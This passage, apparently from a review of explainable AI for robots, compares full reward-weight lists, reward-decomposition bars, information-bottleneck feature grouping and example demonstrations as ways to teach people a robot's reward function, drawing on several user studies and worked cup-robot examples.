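In Sanneman and Shah's 2022 experiments, full weight lists stayed effective as the feature count rose. Apart from these results, a full list shows the whole reward function, while every other format leaves out part of it or makes the reader infer it. A teacher reading the list can see that the weight for closeness to the person is −4 when it should be −5, an error that the robot's choice between routes A and B didn't reveal.

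Only a full list lets a reader draw conclusions from what is missing. If it has no line for how full the cup is, the robot ignores fullness. In a list of the five heaviest features, the missing line could mean the same thing, or it could mean that fullness ranked sixth.

The reader also doesn't have to memorize anything. A teacher can look up any weight, which takes a little more scanning with eight features than with three but no more thought. If the designer sorts the list by weight, the reader can copy the ranking from it.

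Some evidence from outside robotics also supports more complete explanations. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of a music recommender by Kulesza and colleagues, in which people understood the system's features better as the explanation became more complete. They also tended to understand the features better than how the system used them. A list of weights likewise explains the features better than how the system uses them.

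### The arithmetic left to the reader

Suppose the designer adds five features (noise, tilt, speed, closeness to the table edge and jerky motion) to the cup robot's original three. The weights and route totals below are made up, as before.

| Feature | Weight | Route A: total | Route B: total | Route A: reward | Route B: reward | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | −1 | 10 | 6 | −10 | −6 | −4 |
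| Closeness to laptop | −3 | 2 | 1 | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| Closeness to person | −5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Noise | −1 | 4 | 3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Tilt | −4 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Speed | −2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Closeness to table edge | −2 | 3 | 1 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Jerky motion | −2 | 2 | 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| **Sum** | | | | **−36** | **−34** | **−2** |

With three features, the reader had to do six multiplications and four additions before comparing the two sums. With eight, the reader has to do 16 multiplications and 14 additions. In general, k features take 2k multiplications and 2(k − 1) additions, so the work grows steadily with the number of features. The chance of a mistake grows too. A reader who gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes the three-feature comparison without a mistake 82 percent of the time, and the eight-feature comparison only 55 percent of the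 time, although not every mistake would change the answer.

A reader can save some work by first subtracting one route's total for each feature from the other's, then multiplying each difference by that feature's weight and adding up the results. Features on which the routes are equal drop out, as tilt does here. That still leaves eight subtractions, seven multiplications and six additions, which is a lot to do in one's head.

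Even when shown every weight, most people would probably look only at the heaviest ones. Here the three heaviest are the person, tilt and the laptop. On those alone, route A scores −10 and route B scores −17, so the reader confidently expects the robot to take A. The robot takes B, because the five lighter features together favor B by 9 points.

Comparing two routes is also an easy case, because finding the best of ten takes 80 multiplications and 70 additions. A calculator would help, but someone without one may also be limited by how many variables a person can combine at once.

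### Predicting the output when the weights are visible

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people predict the output of models that estimate apartment prices. The models are similar in form to reward functions that are weighted sums of features, since they use linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results along with a constant. But participants only had to predict one number per apartment, and didn't have to work out which of several routes an agent would prefer.

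For their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Four groups got help from a model that predicted apartment prices. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price for each of the ten ordinary test apartments. After ten practice apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict for new ones.

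People who saw two weights made the smallest errors, and people who saw all eight made the largest, even larger than those of people who saw no weights. The same groups did best and worst in a second experiment, which had 750 new participants and used prices typical of the whole United States.

The second of these findings is weaker than the first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted that the visible two-feature model would be easiest, but they looked at the eight-weight group only after seeing the results. Their test compared that group with the other three combined, including the easy two-weight group, so it doesn't establish that eight visible weights are worse than eight hidden ones, though the averages suggest they are.

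One possible explanation is the arithmetic. Predicting a price from two weights takes two multiplications and two additions, while eight weights take eight of each. Participants received a flat $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for careful sums. People who weren't shown the weights couldn't calculate the price but could guess from the practice prices, which may have worked better than a rough sum of eight terms. Two weights were few enough to learn. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had worked with the visible two-feature model gave their own estimates close to its prediction before they had seen it, probably because they remembered the price it assigned per bathroom and per square foot.

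Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention another possible cause. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and people may have taken this for a mistake. If two features overlap in a robot's learned reward function, even an accurate and complete list of weights could mislead someone who reads one weight on its own.

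With reward-decomposition bars, the reader does not have to do the multiplication. Anderson and colleagues tested them with a game in which a trained agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four objects on each turn. For each choice, the agent predicted six types of reward, such as the points from damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. The study, which first appeared in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI. One group saw the reward bars, one saw saliency maps (images that highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions), one saw both and one saw neither. On each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's move before they saw the move and its explanation. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored.

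Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group. The bars appear to have helped, because the two groups that saw them, taken together, scored significantly higher than the two that didn't. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The bars helped less with prediction. Anderson and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely from turn to turn, with no sign that any group improved. The groups that saw bars had the highest accuracy on only five of the 14 turns. Three of those turns involved enemy tanks, which the agent ignored unless a tank was the only enemy. People who saw only bars were the least likely to mention the current state of the game when they explained a prediction, perhaps because they spent too much time on the chart.

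The number of bars still grows with the number of features and options. Six reward types and four possible moves put 24 bars on the screen, and the eight-feature cup example would need 16 bars for two routes and 80 for ten. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more compact version, the reward difference explanation, which shows what the agent gains or loses on each type of reward by taking one action instead of another. The last column of the cup table is an explanation of this kind. It needs eight bars for two routes, and the reader only has to judge whether the bars above zero add up to more than those below, but it compares only one pair of routes.

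### Noticing mistakes

A teacher inspects a robot's reward function largely to find errors, so it matters whether seeing the weights helps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in their study. Their models added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they priced it far too high. Participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than those who couldn't, and the same thing happened in the second experiment.

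The number of features seemed to make little difference to this effect, so the fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model. Two visible weights were still enough to make people less critical, so long lists can't be the whole cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. To test this, they showed some participants a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible weights made no significant difference in that group, or in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own price before seeing the model.

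This result applies less directly to teachers than it may seem to, because participants were pricing apartments and nobody asked them to check the model. The researchers, however, used the weights to find the fault. They saw how much the model added per bathroom and designed the odd apartment around that number, and they note that a model with hidden weights would have been harder to probe. A teacher who reads a reward function to approve or reject it is more like the researchers than the participants. The fault was also a missing relation between two features, which can't be seen in any single line. A weight of −4 that should be −5 is much easier to spot, provided the teacher knows what the number should be.

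In the tank experiment, the displayed numbers revealed a fault in the agent. It expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these estimates while it was still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit its own side. Its play gave little sign of the problem. Eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen reward bars. About half of the participants saw bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that group is about 1 in 250. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because Anderson and colleagues chose this observation from 18 categories of comment after the fact. Most people who saw the bars still missed the fault.

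### What extra length costs

Lage, Chen and colleagues measured more directly how much difficulty length adds in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They wrote sets of rules such as "if it is sunny, then spices or vegetables" and told participants that a machine had learned them from the preferences of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One version was about food and the other about medicine. Participants had to predict the machine's recommendation, check a recommendation against the rules, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would change the answer. In the experiment on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines.

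Each added line slowed people by about one second (1.0 in the food version and 1.2 in the medical one), so going from two lines to ten made them eight or nine seconds slower. The text and the results table differ on which version's effect was significant, but the two estimates are close. People also found longer rule sets slightly harder to use. Length had no significant effect on accuracy in either version. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier account of this work, reports the same main pattern, with a slight downward trend in accuracy as length increased.

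Lage and colleagues think accuracy held up because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 128 of the 300 recruited for the two length experiments. The excluded people might have done worse with the longer rule sets, but the study can't show whether they would.

Another of their experiments supports long lists over lists shortened with new terms. Each newly defined concept in an explanation added about six seconds, several times as much as an ordinary line added. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules repeated a condition in full each time than when the explanation named the condition and defined it separately. Replacing several lines with one new term can therefore make an explanation shorter but slower to read.

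*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested a different way to shorten an explanation. A contrastive explanation describes only how an agent differs from something the reader already knows. For the cup robot, it might be "the same weights as last week, except that closeness to the person is now −4". This takes one line instead of eight, but the reader has to remember the other seven weights.

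The experiment tested explanations of policies rather than reward functions. Participants used decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions that end in an action, to predict an agent's next step in a maze. Complete trees gave the agent's action at the end of every branch. Contrastive trees gave "same as Alice" wherever the agent behaved like Alice, a fictional player whose simple rule participants had memorized. Small trees had four or five endings, and large ones had nine or ten. Of the 87 people recruited, 36 failed the practice questions and were excluded from the analysis.

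People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete tree was the smaller one. When the complete tree had about twice as many endings as the contrastive one, neither speed nor accuracy differed significantly, though accuracy was 84 percent with the complete tree and 92 percent with the contrastive one. The contrastive trees never did significantly better on any measure. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that remembering Alice's rule may have taken as much effort as the shorter tree saved. They kept every tree small enough to fit on a screen, and they expect much larger complete trees to be very hard to understand.

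Both studies probably understate how hard a long weight list is to use, because their readers could skip most of the explanation. Someone using a rule set looks for the line that applies. Someone using a decision tree follows one branch, so the large trees took at most five questions and the small trees at most three. These tasks resemble looking up one weight. To score a route, the reader has to use every line, multiplying and adding for each one.

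### Replies to the overload objection

According to the overload objection, a complete explanation is of little use if people can't take it in. The tank experiment gives the most vivid evidence for this. On three turns, people who saw both bars and saliency maps predicted the agent's move least accurately, and people who saw no explanation did best. On one of these turns, a participant who saw no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to combine everything in them and got it wrong. Another wrote that "it was confusing all around to figure out the main factor". Showing both explanations also added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone, and the group that saw both accounted for 63 percent of the timeouts.

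The experiment can't show that the number of reward features caused this, because the agent had six reward types in every condition. The overwhelmed group saw two kinds of explanation, with up to four rows of saliency maps compared with one row for the maps-only group. A long list of weights on its own is much less to take in. However, people who saw the bars reported significantly higher mental demand on the NASA Task Load Index than people who saw only maps.

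More effort also doesn't have to mean worse understanding. Lage and colleagues' participants spent more time on longer explanations but didn't make significantly more mistakes. The extra seconds matter little to a teacher who has a few minutes to review a robot before it starts work, but a complete list may well be the wrong format for an operator who has to react while the robot is moving.

Leaving out information doesn't reliably make an explanation easier to use. Narayanan and colleagues' shorter explanations were not significantly faster to use, and participants who never saw the weights of the two-feature price model predicted its output less accurately than those who did.

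Some of the harm can also be undone without removing any weights. The message about the unusual apartment did this, although the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to detect such cases, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Anderson and colleagues also recommend explanations on demand. But people have to know when to ask. A reader misled by a partial list, as in the earlier example of route C, has no reason to open the full list until the arm does something unexpected.

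A computer could do the arithmetic for the reader. The robot has to score its options anyway, so a display could list every feature and its weight next to the total for any route the reader draws. The reader would then need the weights only to check whether they are right, which is what a full list is best for. But people might predict well with such a display without learning anything about the reward function, so a researcher would have to remove it before testing what they understood.

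## The case for grouping features

Even when a display does the arithmetic, the reader still has to check every line of the list. Supporters of grouping would shorten the list. They argue that people rarely reason about twenty things one by one and instead sort them into a few kinds, so an explanation that is already sorted should keep most of the understanding with less effort. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, only the full weight list supported understanding better than hand-made groups did.

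Sanneman and colleagues find further support for grouping features in research on language. A language with a word for crimson lets a speaker be more exact than one that has only red, but its speakers have to learn more words. Across many languages, the words for colors, relatives and pronouns come close to the best possible balance between exactness and simplicity. Similarly, people who sketch an object keep the details that matter for its use and give up likeness. None of this research concerns robots, and it doesn't show how many groups a designer should make or which features belong together.

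### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek published in 1999, turns that choice into a calculation. It uses three quantities. X is the input, such as a square on a map. Y is what someone wants to predict from it, here the reward. Z is the group that the explanation puts the input in. The method looks for the grouping that maximizes

I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

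The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits that the group carries about the reward. The second, I(X;Z), is the number of bits it carries about the input, which Sanneman and colleagues call the complexity of the explanation. The designer chooses β, the penalty per bit of complexity. The method merges almost everything when β is high and keeps fine distinctions when it is low.

Complexity is calculated by dividing the probability of each input's group given that input by the group's overall probability, taking the base-2 logarithm, and averaging over the inputs. For example, an explanation might split eight equally likely inputs with rewards of 1 to 8 into a low group (1 to 4) and a high group (5 to 8). Each input belongs to its group with certainty, and each group contains half the inputs, so the complexity is log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit.

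Distortion is the average squared error when someone knows only the group and guesses the group's average reward, which is the best possible guess. In the low group, that guess is 2.5. The errors are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares average 1.25. The average for the high group is also 1.25.

| Grouping | Groups | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 1 | 0 | 5.25 |
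| The reward of 8 alone, the rest together | 2 | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| Low half and high half | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Odd rewards and even rewards | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Neighboring pairs | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Each input alone | 8 | 3 | 0 |

If the groups consist of neighbors, the first bit removes 4 of the 5.25 units of distortion, the second removes 1 and the third removes 0.25. Grouping makes sense because the last distinctions take as many bits as the first but remove much less distortion. The table also shows that the number of groups doesn't determine how many bits are needed or how much distortion is removed. Two groups can take 0.54 bits or 1 bit, and two groups that take 1 bit can remove most of the distortion or, if they are split into odd and even, almost none.

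The odd and even split shows a weakness in the original formula. All eight rewards are different, so splitting them into odd and even or into low and high halves leaves four possibilities and gives 1 bit about the reward. Informativeness therefore rates the two splits equally, because it treats rewards as labels and ignores that 4 is closer to 5 than to 8. Sanneman and colleagues give this as their reason for judging explanations by distortion. A designer could also use distortion to choose the grouping, by multiplying the number of bits by a weight, adding the distortion and picking the lowest total. With a weight of 2 per bit, the low and high halves have the lowest total, 3.25, compared with 5.25 for one group, 4.25 for four and 6 for eight. With a weight below 0.25, showing all eight rewards separately gives the lowest total.

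### The grid and color experiments

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether distortion predicts what people understand and whether complexity predicts their workload. They released a preprint in October 2023 and presented the study in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and transparency in computing.

The first experiment used the five-by-five grid. In one version, called the Manhattan grid, the best square was worth 1 and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, so neighboring squares had similar values. In the other, each square had a random reward between −1 and 1. In the second experiment, people planned a path that collected colored samples, and the reward depended on how much blue a color contained. In one version, the reward rose smoothly with the amount of blue. In the other, the blue scale was cut into eight bins with scrambled rewards, so two almost identical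 colors could be worth 0.5 and −0.5.

Participants saw a heat map of each group's average reward. A solver made the groups at five levels of complexity, producing between one and eight regions. If it had always grouped by the true reward, more complex maps would always have had less distortion, and the researchers could not have separated the effects of complexity and distortion. So Sanneman and colleagues also had it group by something less relevant, such as a square's column or how much red a color contained.

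The Manhattan grid shows how much the choice of regions matters. With all 25 squares weighted equally, treating the grid as one region gives a distortion of 0.23. Dividing it into five vertical strips takes 2.32 bits and reduces the distortion to 0.11. Separating the squares within two steps of the best one from the rest takes only 0.99 bits and reduces it to 0.07, so this two-region map is both simpler and more accurate than the strips. Seven bands, one for each distance from the best square, take 2.54 bits and have no distortion.

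Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 completed the color survey. Sanneman and colleagues excluded six people from the first and two from the second for failed attention checks or incomplete answers, which left 45 in each. Each participant saw one map for each of the two reward functions. There were 15 maps per reward function, so only about three people saw each map. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores are ordered. Where it shows no p-value, p was below 0.001.

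| Reward function | Feature ranking with distortion | Best demonstration with distortion | Workload with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colors, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colors, scrambled | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

Feature ranking fell as distortion rose in all four cases. The link between workload and complexity was much weaker, and only the random grid showed it clearly. The two p-values for color also look one-sided. In a two-sided test with 45 people, correlations of that size give p-values of about 0.11 and 0.24.

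When Sanneman and colleagues pooled the two reward functions in each experiment and allowed for differences between people, the effects on workload and ranking became significant in both experiments. The effect on demonstrations became significant in the grid but not in the color task (p = 0.12).

The pooled results for the grid give a rough idea of what grouping buys. The fitted lines are

Best demonstration = 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion

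Workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

On the Manhattan grid, these predict a demonstration score of 0.52 and a workload of 80 for a map with one region, which gives people no information. They predict 0.86 and 113 for the two-region map, and 1.02 and 165 for the complete map with seven bands. By this estimate, two regions give about two thirds of the complete map's improvement in score for about 40 percent of its extra workload. Sanneman and colleagues suggest choosing an acceptable workload, finding the corresponding complexity, and then picking the grouping with the least distortion. A workload limit of 130 would allow 1.5 bits. The researchers warn that the true relationship may not be linear, because an explanation might become harder to interpret if it gets too simple.

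### How much of this is understanding

The correlation of −0.97 is suspiciously strong for a measurement of human understanding. The ranking question appeared together with the heat map, so participants could read the order off the colors. The map shows more of the order as the number of regions grows, from none with one region to all of it with seven bands. The score therefore mostly measures how much information the map contains, plus any copying mistakes. That is useful to a teacher who will have the explanation at hand, but it doesn't show what the teacher would remember after putting it away.

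The scores are also oddly low. With no distortion, the fitted line predicts a ranking score of only 0.35, although a perfect ranking should score 1. If people had misread the exact maps, their scores would have varied too much to give a correlation of −0.97. Some detail of the scoring, perhaps how it treated ties, probably kept the maximum low. This doesn't change the direction of the effect, but it means that 0.35 can't be read as the share of the reward function that people understood.

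The study gives more support for grouping features to save effort than for grouping them to prevent overload. If long explanations overwhelm people, understanding should fall at some point as the map gains regions, even while distortion goes down. Sanneman and colleagues could have tested this with their maps, some of which had similar distortion but different complexity, but their pooled models related understanding only to distortion and workload only to complexity. In the grid, scores were highest with the finest maps. Eight regions may be too few to overwhelm anyone, particularly with no time limit. Within that range, a designer who cares only about understanding would show all the detail, and the reason to merge regions is to reduce workload.

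The color task shows that the display can undo the benefit of a good grouping. In the grid task, the heat map lay on the same grid as the route, but in the color task people had to find a sample's color on a separate chart, look up its value and carry that back to the route. Some of the colors were also hard to tell apart, and lucky guesses may have made the demonstration scores less reliable. The fitted workload for a zero-bit explanation was 156 in the color task and 80 in the grid task. That difference equals the workload added by about two bits of explanation, though different people took part and the tasks differ in other ways. Removing a lookup step might therefore reduce readers' workload more than merging regions would.

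Rewards that vary abruptly seemed to group less well. Ranking followed distortion more closely on the Manhattan grid than on the random one, and slightly more closely for smooth color rewards than for scrambled ones. Sanneman and colleagues call this only some evidence, and two pairs of reward functions can't provide much more. For grid demonstrations, the correlation was slightly weaker with the Manhattan reward (−0.63) than with the random one (−0.68). A difference is still plausible, because the number of bits doesn't depend on where the members of a group lie. Two groups of squares take about 1 bit whether they fill the left and right halves of a map or alternate like a chessboard, but the halves are far easier to describe and remember.

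### From regions to named features

These experiments varied the regions of a map, not the number of named features. The information bottleneck can also work on a list of weights, if we treat each feature as an input and its weight as the quantity to predict. For example, the cup robot has eight features, with weights of −5 for closeness to the person, −4 for tilt, −3 for closeness to the laptop, −2 each for speed, table edge and jerky motion, and −1 each for path length and noise. Two designers might each sort these features into three groups.

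| Designer's rule | Groups and average weights | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | Person and tilt (−4.5); laptop, speed, table edge and jerky motion (−2.25); path length and noise (−1) | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Similar meaning | Person, laptop and table edge (−3.33); tilt, speed, jerky motion and noise (−2.25); path length (−1) | 1.41 | 1.18 |

Groups of features with similar weights predict the robot's choice well. Compared with route B, route A has 2 units less from the heavy group, 3 more from the middle group and 5 more from the light group. This gives an estimated reward 2.75 lower for A, so the robot should take B. It does, and the true gap is 2. A reader who looked only at the three heaviest features expected A. The three groups do better here than three single features because they include every feature.

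Groups of features with similar meanings are easier to name. "Keep away from things" and "move gently" need no explanation, while a reader has to memorize an odd category like "closeness to the person or tilting the cup." But suppose the arm can stay one unit farther from the person by going one unit closer to the table edge. Under the true weights, this raises the reward by 3. Grouping by meaning puts the person and the edge together, so a reader of that explanation sees no difference. The designer has to choose between groups that people can name and groups that predict well, and the formula accounts only for prediction.

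The result also depends on units. If the designer measures path length in centimeters instead of meters, its weight shrinks to a hundredth, and the feature may end up in another group even though the robot behaves the same. Features need comparable scales before anyone groups them by weight.

Grouping whole situations has a different problem, because the exact solver needs a reward for every possible input and each added feature multiplies the number of inputs. If each feature has ten possible values, three features make 1,000 inputs and eight make 100 million. Sanneman and colleagues expect the exact method to slow down considerably on larger grids and suggest that newer approximate methods could replace it.

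They also list their use of the true reward function as a limitation. This matters less for a robot that explains itself, because the robot can compute groups from the reward function it learned. It is still a problem when the reward function is a neural network that has no list of features.

### Groups by hand, by formula and by language model

Grouping features with a formula lets a designer set the amount of detail and measure how much each grouping loses, which grouping by hand does not. A person grouping by hand can take account of which features readers already think belong together. Sanneman and colleagues did not compare the two methods on the same reward function, so hand-made groups might teach people more even if they have more distortion.

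Some recent evidence favors grouping features when no relevant information is lost. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested how well people learned rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti, such as which cacti grow slowly. Each participant saw two explained examples per domain and then classified six new ones without explanations. Some explanations merged details that led to the same conclusion, such as a habitat of "water or mud", some dropped details that made no difference, and some did both. People who saw merged details classified more accurately than people who saw the full explanation (p = 0.009).

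This is a better test of learning than the heat maps, because people could no longer see the explanations when they answered. It also helps explain why each newly defined concept slowed Lage and colleagues' readers by six seconds, a result that seemed to count against grouping. Saribatur and colleagues listed the members of the group side by side instead of introducing a new term, so there was no definition to look up, and people who saw merged details were no slower than those who saw the full explanation. For the cup robot, this suggests writing "person or tilt: −4.5" rather than inventing a name for the pair.

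The study is small, though, and the overall test for accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Random assignment put 44 people in the group that saw both changes and 15 to 19 in each of the others. These sizes add up to 97, but the paper reports 99 participants. Its claim that removing details saves time rests on the group with both changes, which was faster than the groups with full explanations or merged details only. The rules also had just six attributes and a yes-or-no answer, and the merged details were designed to be interchangeable, unlike features with different weights.

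Reward models for language systems need automatic grouping most, because nobody wrote their features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of human preferences into written principles and evaluates them with AI annotators, which checks that the principles carry information but not that people can use them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a reward model into features with index numbers above 60,000. That is too many to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, describes each feature from texts that activate it. One feature responds to calculations and programming, for example, and another to privacy and respect. These descriptions make single features readable, but the list still has tens of thousands of entries that someone would have to group.

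Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, do both steps at once. They start with a model that predicts a person's choices with a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, none of which has a recognizable meaning. A language model writes reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into a few named dimensions. For movies, the ten dimensions include emotional depth, action intensity and humor intensity. The language model then judges which of two options scores higher on each dimension, and a regression finds the matching direction among the 4,096 numbers.

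The ten dimensions covered only about 15 percent of the variation between options, for both movies and moral dilemmas, but they predicted people's choices at least as well as the ten directions that cover the most variation. The odd and even split also showed that a grouping's value depends on which differences it keeps. Language-model answers were harder to summarize. Fifteen dimensions covered 6 percent of their variation and overlapped much more.

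In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between movies, each making 20 choices. A model that learned weights on the ten named dimensions predicted left-out choices better than one that learned weights on ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. Other participants also saw, after each choice, what the model inferred about them and could correct it. In both experiments, they preferred a summary of their preferences that used their corrections over one that didn't.

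That preference is poor evidence of understanding. With movies, people who could only keep or remove the model's inferences clearly preferred the corrected summary, but the corrections did not improve accuracy (a change of −0.7 points, p = 0.84). Both summaries also used the same ten dimensions, so the comparison tested the corrections, not the grouping. Participants were also reading about their own tastes, which they already knew, whereas a robot's teacher has to learn something new from the explanation. Wojtowicz and colleagues could get closer to that situation with their existing data by giving one participant's ten-line profile to a stranger and asking the stranger to predict that participant's choices.

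## The case for showing example behaviors

A weight list or a set of groups helps only if the reader knows what the labels mean, and a neural network's features often have no labels. Example behaviors don't depend on labels, because the person watches what the robot does. People already learn about each other this way, as when a passenger knows after a few rides with a friend whether to expect a sudden lane change. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, want passengers to learn sooner what to expect from a self-driving car. They argue that passengers need only a sense of the trade-offs the car makes, not the ability to write down its reward function or score a route correctly.

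### Inferring weights from choices

Each choice a robot makes rules out the weights under which another available route would have scored higher. If a, b and c are again the penalties on path length, the laptop and the person, the arm's choice of route A over route B was consistent with several sets of penalties, including (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 4). If the viewer then sees the arm take a detour with totals (14, 0, 0) instead of a short cut with totals (5, 0, 2), the arm has added 9 units of path to avoid 2 units of closeness to the person. So 9a is less than 2c, which means c is more than 4.5 times a. That rules out both wrong candidates but not the true penalties, (1, 3, 5).

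The viewer now has a lower limit on c but no upper limit, because an arm that would take a much longer detour to avoid a person would have made the same two choices. More clips of cautious behavior would not supply an upper limit, so the viewer has to see the arm accept some closeness. If the detour had a path length of 16, the arm would take the short cut, which scores −15 against −16 for the detour, so c must be less than 5.5 times a. These last two clips place c within 10 percent of its true value.

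### How the number of examples grows

Ranking n features by weight means picking one of n! possible orders, which takes log₂(n!) bits. That is 2.6 bits for three features, 6.9 for five and 15.3 for eight. Each answer to a question like "which of these two routes is better?" gives at most one bit, so a viewer who learns the ranking by asking such questions needs at least 7 answers for five features and 16 for eight.

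A robot can use its own weights to choose examples, so it needs fewer of them. If eight features all have different weights, it can show seven choices, each between two routes that differ only on two features next to each other in the ranking. The viewer learns that the person matters more than tilt, tilt more than the laptop, and so on down the list. The remaining bits come from which pairs the robot chooses to show. Twelve features would take 11 clips this way, while a viewer who doesn't know the order would need to ask at least 29 questions. But the table has to allow routes that differ on only those two features, and the viewer has to remember all the clips and link them together.

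As the cup example showed, someone who ranks all the features correctly can still predict the wrong route. To learn how much more one feature matters than another, the viewer needs a lower and an upper limit. If each clip gives one limit, comparing every other feature with path length takes 4 clips for three features and 14 for eight. A full list of weights for eight features needs only eight lines.

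A richer demonstration can give more than one bit. A robot that picks one of the 70 shortest paths across a five-by-five grid can reveal up to log₂(70), or 6.1, bits, so three such paths could in principle supply the 15.3 bits for eight features. In the teaching system of *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), each demonstration puts several limits on the weights, while a wrong answer to a test question adds one limit to the system's estimate of what the learner believes. But viewers get those bits only if they compare the path with the ones the robot didn't take, and *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cautions that people are unlikely to go through a route state by state and consider every other action.

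### Choosing examples for people who infer roughly

Huang and colleagues tested how much difference this makes, using a simulated car whose reward function had five features: closeness to another car, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning and distance from the goal. Their program could place the car in 21,216 highway situations, each with one other car. It modeled a viewer who starts by considering many possible sets of weights, then picked the clips that would leave the viewer most confident in the true set.

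For a viewer who reasons exactly, the program picked just one clip. Every set of weights it considered led to a slightly different path in that situation, so the viewer could identify the right set from the path shown. Real people can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also modeled viewers who make approximate inferences. Some of these viewers reject a set of weights only if its best path is far from the one on the screen. Others compare paths by their reward or by the type of maneuver, and some lower their confidence in a set of weights without rejecting it.

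The researchers then showed the clips to people recruited online, 161 of whom passed an attention check. For each of six new situations, participants chose which of four paths matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence. Their score was the confidence rating, counted as negative if they chose wrongly.

The clips chosen for viewers who judge by visible distance worked best, and significantly better than the single clip chosen for exact reasoners (p = 0.025). That p-value overstates the evidence, because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five approximate models before running the test. Clips from most of the other models did little better than the exact reasoners' clip. Clips from the best model didn't significantly beat eight clips of random situations (p = 0.23). The number of clips barely correlated with people's scores (r = 0.03).

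It mattered more whether people had seen both ways the car could handle a type of situation. When merging, for example, the car could speed up and cut in ahead of the other car or slow down and merge behind it. People who saw only one of these did worse on tests of the other than people who had seen neither, apparently because they assumed the car would always do what they had seen. A careful reasoner would have inferred only a one-sided limit on the car's priorities. When people were also shown the missing maneuvers, clips chosen using the best model beat random clips (p = 0.049), but only without a correction for the number of tests.

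These results suggest that people learned what the car does in each type of situation more than they inferred the five weights. A viewer who had learned the weights from clips of merging could have used them to predict how the car would respond to a tailgater. If people mostly learn maneuvers, the number of clips they need depends on the number of maneuvers. Viewers would then need no more clips after a sixth feature was added if the car drove the same way, but several more if the feature led to new maneuvers. That would give some support to Sanneman and Shah's 2021 expectation that behavior formats would work best for complex rewards, but only where the new situations resemble the examples.

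### Teaching in steps

Lee, Admoni and Simmons adapted ideas from classroom teaching, starting with *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) describes the whole series of studies. In one of their tasks, a robot delivers a package across a grid with patches of mud. When the robot makes a short detour around the mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for a step.

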